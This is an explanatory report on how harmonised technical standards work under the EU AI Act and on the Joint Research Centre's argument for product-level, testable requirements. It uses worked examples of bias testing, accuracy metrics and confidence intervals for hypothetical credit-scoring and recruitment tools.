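# The Joint Research Centre's case for product-level, testable standards under the EU AI Act

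## How technical standards work under the AI Act, and what the JRC published

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, leaves most systems alone, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These can include AI in medical devices or education. The Act states the duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to technical standards, documents that set out agreed ways to design, test or manage something.

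The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, has twice examined what those standards should contain. In May 2023 it published *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues. A shorter policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, followed in October 2024. The JRC argues that existing international standards only partly cover the Act, because they mostly help organisations manage their own risks, while the Act regulates products that can harm other people. It wants European standards to set clear requirements that someone can check on the AI system itself, without imposing one fixed numerical limit on every system.

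### How EU product law divides the work

The division of labour between law and standards long predates the AI Act. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have limited product laws to "essential requirements", the broad conditions a product must meet, and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission gave this account in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into how the Commission oversees AI standards. The current system is the New Legislative Framework, a set of EU acts from 2008 and 2019 on accrediting testing bodies, marketing products and policing markets.

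Technical standards are needed because some of the Act's requirements are worded broadly. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) cites, among other examples, the requirements that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system and that its data have "appropriate statistical properties". These duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider cannot tell from this wording which statistics to compute, or what counts as effective oversight of a system that handles thousands of cases a day.

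A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to show how providers can meet legal requirements. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts assume it meets the corresponding parts of the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system's conformity has to disprove it.

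Under Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". For example, a provider that follows a standard covering only logging is not presumed to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may interpret the law itself, with help from lawyers or industry guides, and demonstrate compliance in its own way, but it then does not get the presumption of conformity. That is a real disadvantage for a small firm with no legal department, which is why the content of a voluntary standard matters so much.

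### From request to citation

The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission lists the legal requirements the standards should cover and sets a delivery date. The Commission consults the standards bodies and other interested groups on a draft, and representatives of the national governments have to approve the text. The standards bodies are private organisations and may refuse the request. *Standard Setting* (2022), a guide by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg updated in 2025, reports that they usually accept, even when they doubt they can deliver on time. For AI, the Commission sent its request to the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. The two had set up a joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

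Working groups in JTC 21 write the drafts. National standards bodies appoint the experts in these groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, and confidentiality rules bar them from sharing working drafts. A text moves forward when the experts agree unanimously or at least reach consensus. Commission officials attend the meetings to explain the law and spot problems early, but they do not vote or help with the drafting.

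A complete draft, which carries the prefix prEN, then goes to public enquiry, and national bodies collect comments from interested parties in their countries. When comments conflict, the working group may seek a compromise, reject a comment and risk a later "no" vote from the country that submitted it, or delete the disputed passage. According to Pouget and colleagues, such deletions can leave the finished standard covering less than the Commission requested. After the enquiry, the national bodies hold a formal vote. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard with the prefix EN.

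Publication by itself has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission first assesses the standard against its request and the law, and cites it only if it meets both. In other fields the Commission often hires outside consultants to do this, but for the AI standards it uses its own staff. They apply a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC, which includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Each standard must also have an annex (Annex Z) that links its clauses to articles of the Act and lists the relevant requirements the standard does not cover. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

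By October 2026, one standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. It covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, and announced its publication at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The citation took effect on 14 October. The other standards were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026. Their lateness is one reason the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

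### The ten areas of the request

The Commission adopted its first standardisation request on AI, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. It replaced that request on 23 June 2025 with C(2025)3871, which appears in full in *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request ties the work to the articles of the final Act and sets a new deadline. Both requests cover the same ten areas.

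| Area | Article of the Act | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Finding and reducing risks to people throughout the system's life |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | Suitable datasets, including checks for unwanted bias |
| Record keeping | 12 | Logs of events while the system runs |
| Transparency | 13 | Information for deployers, the organisations that use the system |
| Human oversight | 14 | People's ability to control the system and override its outputs |
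| Accuracy | 15(3) | How well the system performs its task, and how the provider measures and declares this |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Resistance to attacks, such as the poisoning of training data |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's internal system for compliance, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Checks before the system reaches the market, by the provider or an outside body |

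Article 11, on technical documentation, has no area of its own in the European Commission's request. The Commission instructs CEN and CENELEC to cover it through the other standards, especially the one on quality management. The request also uses "accuracy" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. The percentage of correct answers is only one possible measure of that ability.

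Most of this work aims to produce horizontal standards, which apply across sectors and types of AI. The request also allows more specific standards where a sector or a kind of system needs them. Standards must reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as accepted good practice. This does not necessarily include research still at the experimental stage.

### Product law for fundamental rights

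EU legislators chose product safety law as the model for the AI Act. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, contrasts the Act with earlier EU laws on digital technology, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act.

That model developed to address physical harm. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that even where existing product rules touch on fairness, the underlying concern tends to be physical harm. For example, medical device standards encourage manufacturers to include diverse groups in clinical studies because differences between groups have physical effects on patients. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, for their own sake. It is meant to prevent harms such as a hiring tool marking down women, even though nobody is physically injured.

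Standards are harder to write for risks to fundamental rights. Risk assessment in established sectors starts from scales of severity, which may run from temporary discomfort through minor injury to permanent impairment or death. No accepted scale exists for violations of privacy or equal treatment. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights, and courts usually decide how to weigh them. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to fix acceptable levels of risk to such rights because they feel they have neither the expertise nor the authority. Pouget and Zuhdi propose that the Commission set these levels instead. For systems that evaluate workers, for example, a consistent gap of 20 percent in scores between protected groups could trigger further investigation. The standard-setters' reluctance is easy to defend on how much unequal treatment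 to tolerate, since that is a political question. It is a weaker reason for not specifying how to measure unequal treatment, which is largely a technical matter.

### Process requirements and product criteria

A process requirement sets out steps a provider must carry out and document, while a product criterion specifies a property the AI system itself must show when tested. In a bakery, a process requirement might be to clean the mixers every evening and sign a log. A product criterion might be a limit on the lead content of the bread, which a laboratory checks on a sample. The bakery could keep a perfect log and still sell contaminated bread if the lead came in with the flour.

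Product criteria can be very exact. For medical tests that diagnose HIV or SARS-CoV-2, the Commission has specified how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which figures to record and what thresholds the test must exceed. Pouget and colleagues think it unlikely that experts can set similar numerical criteria for AI, because the field is too diverse and lacks the decades of experience with stable product types on which a limit for lead in food is based. They expect AI standards to describe processes and rely on expert judgement.

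A standard can also fall between setting one number for all systems and prescribing only a procedure. It can require a provider to choose a measure of accuracy and a minimum level, justify both by the system's purpose and risks, and then test the system against them. Choosing and justifying are process requirements, but once the provider has committed to the level, it serves as a product criterion for that system. The JRC recommends something close to this.

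The Commission's instructions support both process-based and product-level standards. In its request, the Commission accepts "process-based" specifications and demands "objectively verifiable criteria" only "where applicable". Its checklist for citation is stricter and calls for requirements on the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. Read literally, that item is hard to reconcile with Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. The Commission nevertheless cited EN 18286, which is a standard about organisations.

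### Who wrote the two JRC documents, and their status

In their 2023 analysis, Soler Garrido and colleagues evaluated how far the standards that JTC 21 was then considering covered the requirements of the proposed Act. They found partial coverage and noted that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. They aimed to show the committee which areas needed more attention, identify other existing standards that might help, and suggest additions to the scope of future ones. The JRC published the analysis on 17 May 2023, five days before the Commission adopted its first request and more than a year before the final Act appeared. Its findings on particular articles therefore concern wording that the legislators could still change.

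The Joint Research Centre's 2024 brief is based on the final text of the AI Act. It describes the characteristics that harmonised standards "are expected to display" and discusses each of the ten areas and its priorities. It contains no new audit of individual standards, and it cites the 2023 analysis for the claim that international standards work tends to protect organisational objectives.

The bibliographic entries list a JRC affiliation for five of the 2023 analysis's eight authors and four of the brief's seven. Tatjana Evas and Antoine-Alexandre André co-wrote both and work at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. Evas is the lead lawyer representing the office in JTC 21, according to the AI Standards Hub's profile page *Tatjana Evas*. André is one of the leading members of the team for AI standardisation, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs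 Network's *Antoine-Alexandre André*.

The brief has no formal authority. According to its disclaimer, the views in it are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect an official position of the Commission, and no standards committee has to follow it. But an expert in JTC 21 had good reason to read it as a forecast of how the Commission would judge the standards. The AI Office assesses the finished standards and can call on the JRC for support, and JRC staff helped to review all the drafts in February 2025. Soler Garrido and colleagues call their 2023 analysis independent, which is fair with respect to the standards bodies but less so with respect to the Commission. When the Commission later reaches the same verdict as the JRC on a standard, their agreement therefore adds little evidence that the verdict is right.

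## Why the JRC finds the ISO/IEC standards insufficient

Most of the international AI standards that JTC 21 could draw on come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write them in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the two bodies that let them adopt an ISO/IEC text in full. If the existing texts had matched the Act, JTC 21 could have skipped much of its drafting.

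### The JRC's reviews from 2021 to 2024

The JRC began checking AI standards against the Act in 2021, the year the Commission proposed it. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) surveyed standards from ISO/IEC and three other bodies and assessed how well they suited the proposed requirements. They left out biometrics and studied in depth only the work of SC 42 and of a security group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

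In *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (January 2023), Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues then reviewed eight documents from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards. JRC experts scored how broadly and deeply each document covered the draft Act's articles. They found useful material on bias, logging and human oversight, and compared some of it with ISO/IEC drafts.

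The main analysis followed in May 2023, and its conclusions were moderate. Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote that the international standards "already partially cover" the draft Act's requirements, and that "many of the identified remaining gaps are already planned to be addressed" by European standards.

A year later the JRC was more critical. In a Commission webinar on 30 May 2024, lead author Josep Soler Garrido again called the coverage partial, but also "often not aligned with the regulation" (slides published as European Commission, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, 2024). The second criticism is more serious, because adding clauses can complete a partial standard but cannot easily fix one written for a different purpose.

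Soler Garrido's examples were ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. The first, from February 2023, offers guidance on managing AI risks. The second, from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. He named four problems, which do not apply equally to both standards: the objectives and the definition of risk, the focus on organisations, the reliance on guidance, and gaps in technical coverage.

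### Two definitions of risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights and the severity of that harm. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard on which 23894 builds, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. The definition in 42001 is just "effect of uncertainty", but it also includes positive effects.

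ISO publications use both definitions of risk. Tatjana Evas of the Commission pointed out at the webinar that the Act's definition agrees with the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European edition of 23894, acknowledges in a note that international standards define risk in significantly different ways and that this "can often cause confusion".

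Despite its ISO 31000 definition of risk, ISO/IEC 42001 also covers risk to people outside the organisation. Its text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged in *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), requires an organisation to assess the possible consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse, and consider the results when it assesses risks. A note also allows it to adopt the Guide 51 definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore overstates the contrast when it argues that no annex can bridge the conceptual gap between the two because 42001 deals with risk to the organisation and the Act with risk to people outside it.

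But 42001 leaves the weighing of these consequences to the organisation. It looks for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and has its own management approve whatever risk remains. As far as these clauses go, a company could record a serious harm to its customers, accept it and still conform. Providers under the Act also make judgements, but with less freedom. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design as far as technically feasible, and only then turn to other safeguards and information for users.

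### A credit-scoring system under both definitions

Suppose a bank builds a system that estimates whether loan applicants will repay, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank is then the provider of a high-risk AI system. The bank wants the system to increase profits and keep defaults low. It would list different risks under each of the two definitions.

| Event | Effect on the bank's objectives | Harm to people |
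|---|---|---|
| The model underestimates defaults in a recession | Heavy losses, so a high priority | Some customers take on debts they cannot repay |
| The model predicts better than expected | Higher profits, which also count as a risk | None, so not on the list |
| A competitor copies the model | Loss of a commercial advantage | None, so not on the list |
| The model rejects creditworthy members of an ethnic minority | A little lost business and possible legal costs | Discrimination, so a high priority |

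The last event can rank low for the bank. In an invented example, 2,000 creditworthy members of the minority apply in a year, and the model wrongly rejects 10 percent of them but only 2 percent of other creditworthy applicants. It therefore rejects 200 of them instead of the 40 it would reject at the lower rate. If the bank earns €300 on an average loan, the 160 extra rejections cost it €48,000, a small loss for a large bank. Under the Act's definition, the risk depends on the 160 people and how badly the refusal affects them.

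Discrimination also exposes the bank to lawsuits and bad publicity, so it belongs on the bank's list of risks, but its weight there depends on how likely someone is to find out. An undetected disparity costs the bank very little, though it harms rejected applicants just as much as a detected one. ISO/IEC 42001 permits the bank to correct for this by making equal treatment one of its objectives, but the Act does not leave that choice to the bank.

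### Organisations instead of products

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in 42001 and describes the standard as governing an organisation's processes, not the placing of a specific system on the market. An organisation may assess its AI systems in groups. A certificate under 42001 is therefore evidence of how the bank runs its AI work in general, and only indirect evidence of the scoring model's quality. Article 9 of the Act, by contrast, applies to each high-risk system. The provider must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them before it reaches the market.

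ISO/IEC 23894 comes somewhat closer to this. It recommends paying particular attention to individual AI projects, since the technology can be complex and unpredictable. But it also recommends aligning the work on each project with the organisation's objectives, so the bank's own priorities again shape the work. In the January 2023 report, Soler Garrido and colleagues concluded that 23894 was not specifically intended for managing risk when developing a concrete product.

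The JRC preferred IEEE 7000 for its focus on the product. The standard describes how designers identify ethical values and risks and translate them into traceable, testable product requirements. But it is neutral about which values to protect and covers only the early stages of design, so the JRC thought it would need additions on both points.

### Guidance in place of requirements

The JRC's complaint about guidance applies well to ISO/IEC 23894. It consists of recommendations, for example that organisations should seek dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the company. It also states that any organisation can customise the guidance to its context.

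A guidance document such as ISO/IEC 23894 cannot give a presumption of conformity, as the Joint Research Centre notes in its 2024 brief. The presumption rests on the claim that a system follows the standard, and somebody must be able to show when that claim is false. A bank that consults nobody ignores the advice in 23894 but does not break any rule in it. If the presumption were available on these terms, the bank could do almost nothing and still claim it, and a market surveillance authority would have no clause to cite against the bank. CEN approved 23894 as a European standard on 12 February 2024 without changing the text, so European adoption did not turn its recommendations into requirements.

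By contrast, 42001 contains requirements, phrased with "shall", and organisations can obtain certification against it. Its weakness is that an organisation may choose its own risk management methods and exclude any of the listed controls if it documents a justification. Two banks could both conform while running very different checks on their scoring models. CEN approved this standard unchanged too, on 13 March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). Without citation in the Official Journal, that approval does not confer a presumption of conformity either.

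### Technical gaps and usable parts

The January 2023 report contains the JRC's most detailed comments on ISO/IEC 23894, then a draft. Soler Garrido and colleagues found the draft's cycle of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks broadly in line with Article 9(2), and its examples of AI-specific risks useful. But they found that it lacked a detailed treatment of how the Act's requirements affect one another, instructions for handling the risks that remain after mitigation, and procedures and metrics for testing.

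*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) reports a harsher conclusion from the May 2023 analysis, that the requirements in 23894 and 42001 are not useful for complying with the Act's risk management rules. Three of the paper's authors work at the JRC, including Cecilia Panigutti, who co-wrote the 2023 analysis. The summary is therefore probably accurate, but it is not independent support for the JRC's view.

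The two assessments are compatible, because the bank can follow the steps of ISO/IEC 23894 in the right order and still start from the wrong list of risks. Golpayegani and colleagues used both standards to work out what a provider's risk documentation should contain.

The JRC's findings in the other nine areas of the standardisation request are less uniform. The table below follows the JRC's 2024 brief, except in the rows on record keeping and human oversight, which follow the January 2023 report by Soler Garrido and colleagues.

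| Area | What existing work offers | What the JRC finds missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measures that support an organisation's general objectives | Measures tied to the risks of the specific system |
| Record keeping | Log formats and practices for software in general | Specifications for logging an AI system's decisions and internal states |
| Transparency | A draft ISO/IEC taxonomy of information about AI systems | Concrete requirements on top of the taxonomy |
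| Human oversight | A draft ISO/IEC catalogue of methods for explaining AI outputs | An assessment of which methods are mature, and more on controlling systems |
| Accuracy | Draft standards for some types of system, such as computer vision | General requirements for choosing metrics and thresholds |
| Robustness | Techniques for certain types of system | General requirements for choosing measures and test conditions |
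| Cybersecurity | ISO/IEC 27000 controls for the underlying computer infrastructure | Requirements on AI-specific attacks, which existing work covers mostly as guidance |
| Quality management | Some technical and organisational clauses of 42001 | A focus on the product and on the risks the Act addresses |
| Conformity assessment | General principles from ISO's CASCO toolbox | Procedures adapted to high-risk AI systems |

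International standards work best where it matters little whose interests are at stake. A bank secures its servers in much the same way whether it wants to protect its trade secrets or its applicants' data, so the ISO/IEC 27000 controls can also be used for the Act. The JRC would also accept a new European standard that refers to suitable clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, as long as the new standard keeps its focus on the Act's risks. In October 2024 the transparency taxonomy was still unpublished, and the JRC called it a potentially "solid foundation" if the final version covered risks to individuals and society.

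Some of the gaps are due to the standards' age. According to the brief, existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. SC 42 can close these gaps by updating its standards, but that would not by itself change whose objectives they serve.

### The case for international standards

Replacing international standards to address the JRC's criticism creates work for standards bodies, which have to write the European versions, and for companies, which have to learn them. Amirifar and Collot, who both work at CEN and CENELEC, argue for alignment with international standards in *Bridging legislation and innovation*. They say that international agreements avoid duplicated work and that common standards lower trade barriers for companies that operate under several sets of rules. JTC 21 can therefore adopt ISO/IEC texts where they are relevant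 and keep the divergence small. Delays in JTC 21 have since strengthened the argument about duplication.

Companies have also already invested in certification. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that 42001 shares its structure with ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows those standards can add it with little effort. For example, a bank certified for information security can extend its existing internal audits and management reviews to AI. The paper accepts the JRC's finding that 42001 does not directly address the Act's specific requirements.

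The JRC agrees with much of this. In January 2023 Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended building on international work because it is efficient and avoids duplication, with adaptations where European law requires them. The European Commission also prefers international standards in principle, but it requested a separate standard on quality management, now EN 18286, because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 had similarly declined by September 2024 to develop two other central standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context".

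This answer justifies separate European standards, but companies still have the extra work of following two sets of rules. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no authoritative mapping between 42001 and the European quality management standard, so each company has to reconcile them itself. ISO/IEC 42005, a newer international document on assessing the impact of AI systems, covers effects on individuals and society and is closer to the Act's aims, but it too is guidance.

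A modified European version of 42001 would save much less than it might seem to. The text already allows the Guide 51 definition of risk, but the new version would have to make that definition compulsory, limit the organisation's freedom to decide which harms are acceptable, and add tests of the individual system. A company certified under the original text would still have to meet all these new requirements. A more modest remedy would be a published mapping between the two standards, which would at least show companies which of their existing audits and records they can reuse.

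## What the JRC asks standards to require, and how it could be tested

The JRC's 2024 brief lists six attributes that harmonised standards for the AI Act should have. Two of them address its criticism of the ISO/IEC documents: standards should be tailored to the Act's objectives and oriented to AI systems and products. The JRC also says standards should cover a product's whole life, from the first design work, when a provider can already spot some risks, to the updates the provider makes after sale.

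Standards should also be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which rules out mere guidance. But the JRC also warns that too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they are abstract or open-ended. It wants precise descriptions of processes, techniques and methods, so that somebody can verify the result. Unlike an instruction to "ensure fairness", an instruction to report error rates separately for each group would meet this demand.

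The other three attributes concern scope. Standards should apply across sectors and types of system, with special rules for a sector or technology "when necessary" and guidance on how to apply the general ones. They should also match the state of the art, which the JRC takes to include high-risk systems built on general-purpose models, such as large language models. That may be hard to reconcile with the Commission's definition of the state of the art as accepted good practice, since there is little accepted practice for the newest systems. Finally, standards should be cohesive. The JRC expects a few core documents that refer to others for detail and spell out the trade-offs between requirements. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trade-off, in which some ways of making a model more accurate also make it easier to attack.

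Few people would object to this list, but it is of limited use to a drafter because the brief gives no test for whether a clause is prescriptive enough. The brief's requirements for individual areas are more informative.

### Demands by area

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that screens job applications, a high-risk use under the Act. The tests suggested for it here are also hypothetical, but they illustrate what the JRC's rather abstract demands could mean in practice.

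The Joint Research Centre wants risk management standards to require strong evidence that the provider has identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks, and that its remedies work. It does not want the standards to prescribe a remedy for every risk. If the screening tool tends to reject older applicants and the provider retrains it to fix this, the provider would have to measure how often the tool rejects them before and after retraining.

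Data standards should tie the provider's measures to those risks. The JRC asks for criteria for choosing measures of data quality, methods for checking whether data are representative, correct and complete, and evidence that the choices suit the system. A provider that trained its tool on the past decisions of firms that mostly hired men would have to examine how this affects women's applications. It would learn little about that risk by counting missing entries.

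For human oversight, the JRC wants "verifiable outcomes", with people taking part in the tests where necessary. A stop button and a training course do not show that recruiters will notice a mistake, so the provider could mix rejections it knows are wrong into the recruiters' normal work and count how many they reverse.

Accuracy is the clearest example of why the choice of measure matters. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. If 2 in 1,000 moles were malignant, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would achieve the same score and miss every cancer. A better measure is recall, the share of actual melanomas that the system finds. But a system can raise its recall by flagging more moles, including harmless ones, so somebody has to decide how many false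 alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. The JRC wants standards to give criteria for such choices, along with reliable methods of measurement and reporting.

Robustness standards should specify the conditions under which a provider tests how well its system copes with errors and unexpected inputs. These conditions vary even between similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two systems that detect disease in medical images, where the test used on each would have revealed little about the other's main risk. Researchers tested the first, for kidney cancer, against six kinds of deliberately manipulated images. They trained the second, for signs of tuberculosis, on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones.

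New cybersecurity attacks appear too quickly for a fixed list of defences to stay current. The JRC therefore wants standards to require a security risk assessment and a plan, set security objectives for the system as a whole, and specify how to test whether the system meets them. For the screening tool, one objective could be that hidden text in a CV does not change the applicant's score.

In the remaining areas, the JRC mostly asks for requirements on records and procedures. Standards should set minimum content for logs and rules for planning them, and ensure that information for deployers is complete and understandable. Quality management should cover the product's whole life. Standards on conformity assessment should define the procedures and the competence required of assessors, including those who work for the provider.

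### Where the brief stops

The Joint Research Centre concedes that it "may not be possible" for standards to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It makes similar concessions for logging, human oversight, robustness and security measures. It asks instead for general requirements that ensure the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

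The Act already requires the provider to have a threshold. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's requirements for such systems. Article 9(8), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" for these tests to suit the intended purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term can naturally be read as a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as a maximum error rate.

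The words "prior defined" matter because a provider that sees its results first can always find a limit that they meet. The documentation rules in Annex IV help with the justification. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the provider must list its accuracy metrics, justify why they are appropriate, and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. Together, Article 9(8) and Annex IV give the JRC's approach a firm legal basis, although neither specifies what counts as a good justification.

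### A recruitment tool under three rules

In a hypothetical test, the provider runs the screening tool on 1,000 qualified applicants from each of two groups. The tool wrongly rejects 80 people (8 percent) in group A and 120 (12 percent) in group B, a gap of 4 percentage points.

Another sample of applicants would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error of the difference is √(0.08 × 0.92/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000), or about 1.3 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.6 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 points. The tool almost certainly treats the groups differently, but the size of the difference remains quite uncertain.

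| Rule | Verdict | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pure process rule: test for bias, record the result, have management review it | Pass, whatever the gap | Whether the test and the review took place and the records are complete |
| Fixed limit of 3 points for all systems | Fail, because 4 is more than 3 | The test data, the calculation and the result of a repeat test |
| JRC's approach: a limit of 5 points, justified and set beforehand | Pass, because 4 is less than 5 | The same, plus the date of the limit and the reasons for it |

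Under the process rule, a gap of 30 points would also pass if management reviewed it. The fixed limit is the easiest to enforce, but it is the same whatever the tool is for. A wrong rejection is more serious if the tool rejects applicants by itself than if a recruiter reads every rejected application.

To judge the 5-point limit, an assessor has to examine the provider's reasons for it, including whether the provider has measured the gap among human recruiters who do the same work and whether another version of the tool could achieve a smaller one. If the recruiters' gap is 2 points, a limit of 5 is hard to defend for a tool that replaces them. The assessor should also examine the metric. The tool accepts 92 percent of qualified applicants from group A and 88 percent from group B. This 4-point gap is within the limit, but it means that a qualified applicant from group B is one and a half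 times as likely to be rejected as one from group A (12 percent versus 8 percent).

The verdicts in the table compare the measured gap with the limit and ignore the confidence interval. A stricter standard could require the whole interval to lie below the limit, and the tool would then fail under both limits because the interval reaches 6.6 points. A more lenient standard could fail a tool only if the whole interval lies above the limit, and the tool would then pass under both. In this case, the choice between a 3-point and a 5-point limit matters less than the rule for handling uncertainty, which the brief doesn't specify. A larger test, with the same error rates and about 6,900 applicants per group, would narrow the interval to roughly 3 to 5 points.

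Most providers of high-risk systems can assess conformity themselves, so an outsider might see the evidence only if a market surveillance authority later asks for it. A dated test plan is the best protection against someone setting the limit after the test.

### Repeating the test

An authority that repeats the test may get different numbers even with the same 2,000 applicants, because many AI systems can produce different outputs for the same input. Suppose the second run wrongly rejects 85 people in one group and 114 in the other. The gap is now 2.9 points, which is within the 3-point limit, so the tool passes the test it failed before.

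*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), a white paper on how to make such standards workable, defines reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. It argues that reproducibility cannot mean identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random seeds (the starting values for the system's random choices) and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the results differ between runs and between machines. Providers would supply a ready-made test environment so that others could easily rerun the test. Safety-relevant results would include confidence intervals.

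This fills a gap in the brief, where the JRC calls for verifiable results but doesn't explain what counts as the same result. For the screening tool, a standard could require testers to do ten runs and compare the average gap with the limit. But more runs do not make up for a small or skewed sample of applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of each ethnic group and still contain too few black women to show how the system treats them.

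### Do providers need fixed numbers?

A provider may justify a limit of 5 points in good faith and later learn that an authority considers 3 the maximum. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations, mostly AI companies, and found substantial uncertainty about what evidence would demonstrate compliance, particularly for bias testing and robustness. One manufacturer could describe its development process clearly but did not know which methods for validating performance an authority would accept.

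The interviews took place before any harmonised standard existed, so they show that companies needed standards, but not necessarily universal limits. For some requirements, Kilian and colleagues themselves favour "threshold-based or goal-oriented" standards, which set a desired outcome and let the provider choose the method, a position fairly close to the JRC's. Kilian also heads a company that tests AI systems and would probably benefit from testable standards, though this does not make the interviewees' uncertainty less real.

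The JRC could reply that a standard can remove much of the guesswork without fixing the limit. The standard can specify which error rates to report, how large the test must be, how to treat the confidence interval and which reasons can justify a limit. Bisconti and Galisai would leave the numerical limits to sector profiles, which are additional standards for particular uses. A general standard would define the family of tests, and a profile, such as one for clinical decision support, would add the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect.

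Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the JRC's plan can work. They read the brief as requiring standards that are both generic and sensitive to context, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition", and they want detailed standards for each domain under the general ones. They overstate the disagreement somewhat when they say the JRC accepts sector-specific rules only when "strictly necessary", since the brief does not use the word "strictly". But they are right that a provider cannot work out from general requirements which disturbances to test for. The JRC's approach therefore depends on more detailed standards that have not yet been written.

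Until they exist, each provider has to work out and defend its own limits, which is expensive. Companies in the study by Kilian and colleagues expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 percent of management's time. A default limit that providers could depart from if they gave reasons would spare small firms some of this work and still be compatible with the brief.

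### Who should decide how much unfairness is acceptable?

The fundamental-rights objection is harder to answer. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that standards may list ways of measuring fairness but should never choose between them, set an acceptable level of unfairness or decide how to trade fairness against performance. In their view, a fairness threshold amounts to a permitted level of discrimination, and a company could use the threshold to claim that its system is "fair enough" and stop improving it. They would leave these decisions to regulators and judges.

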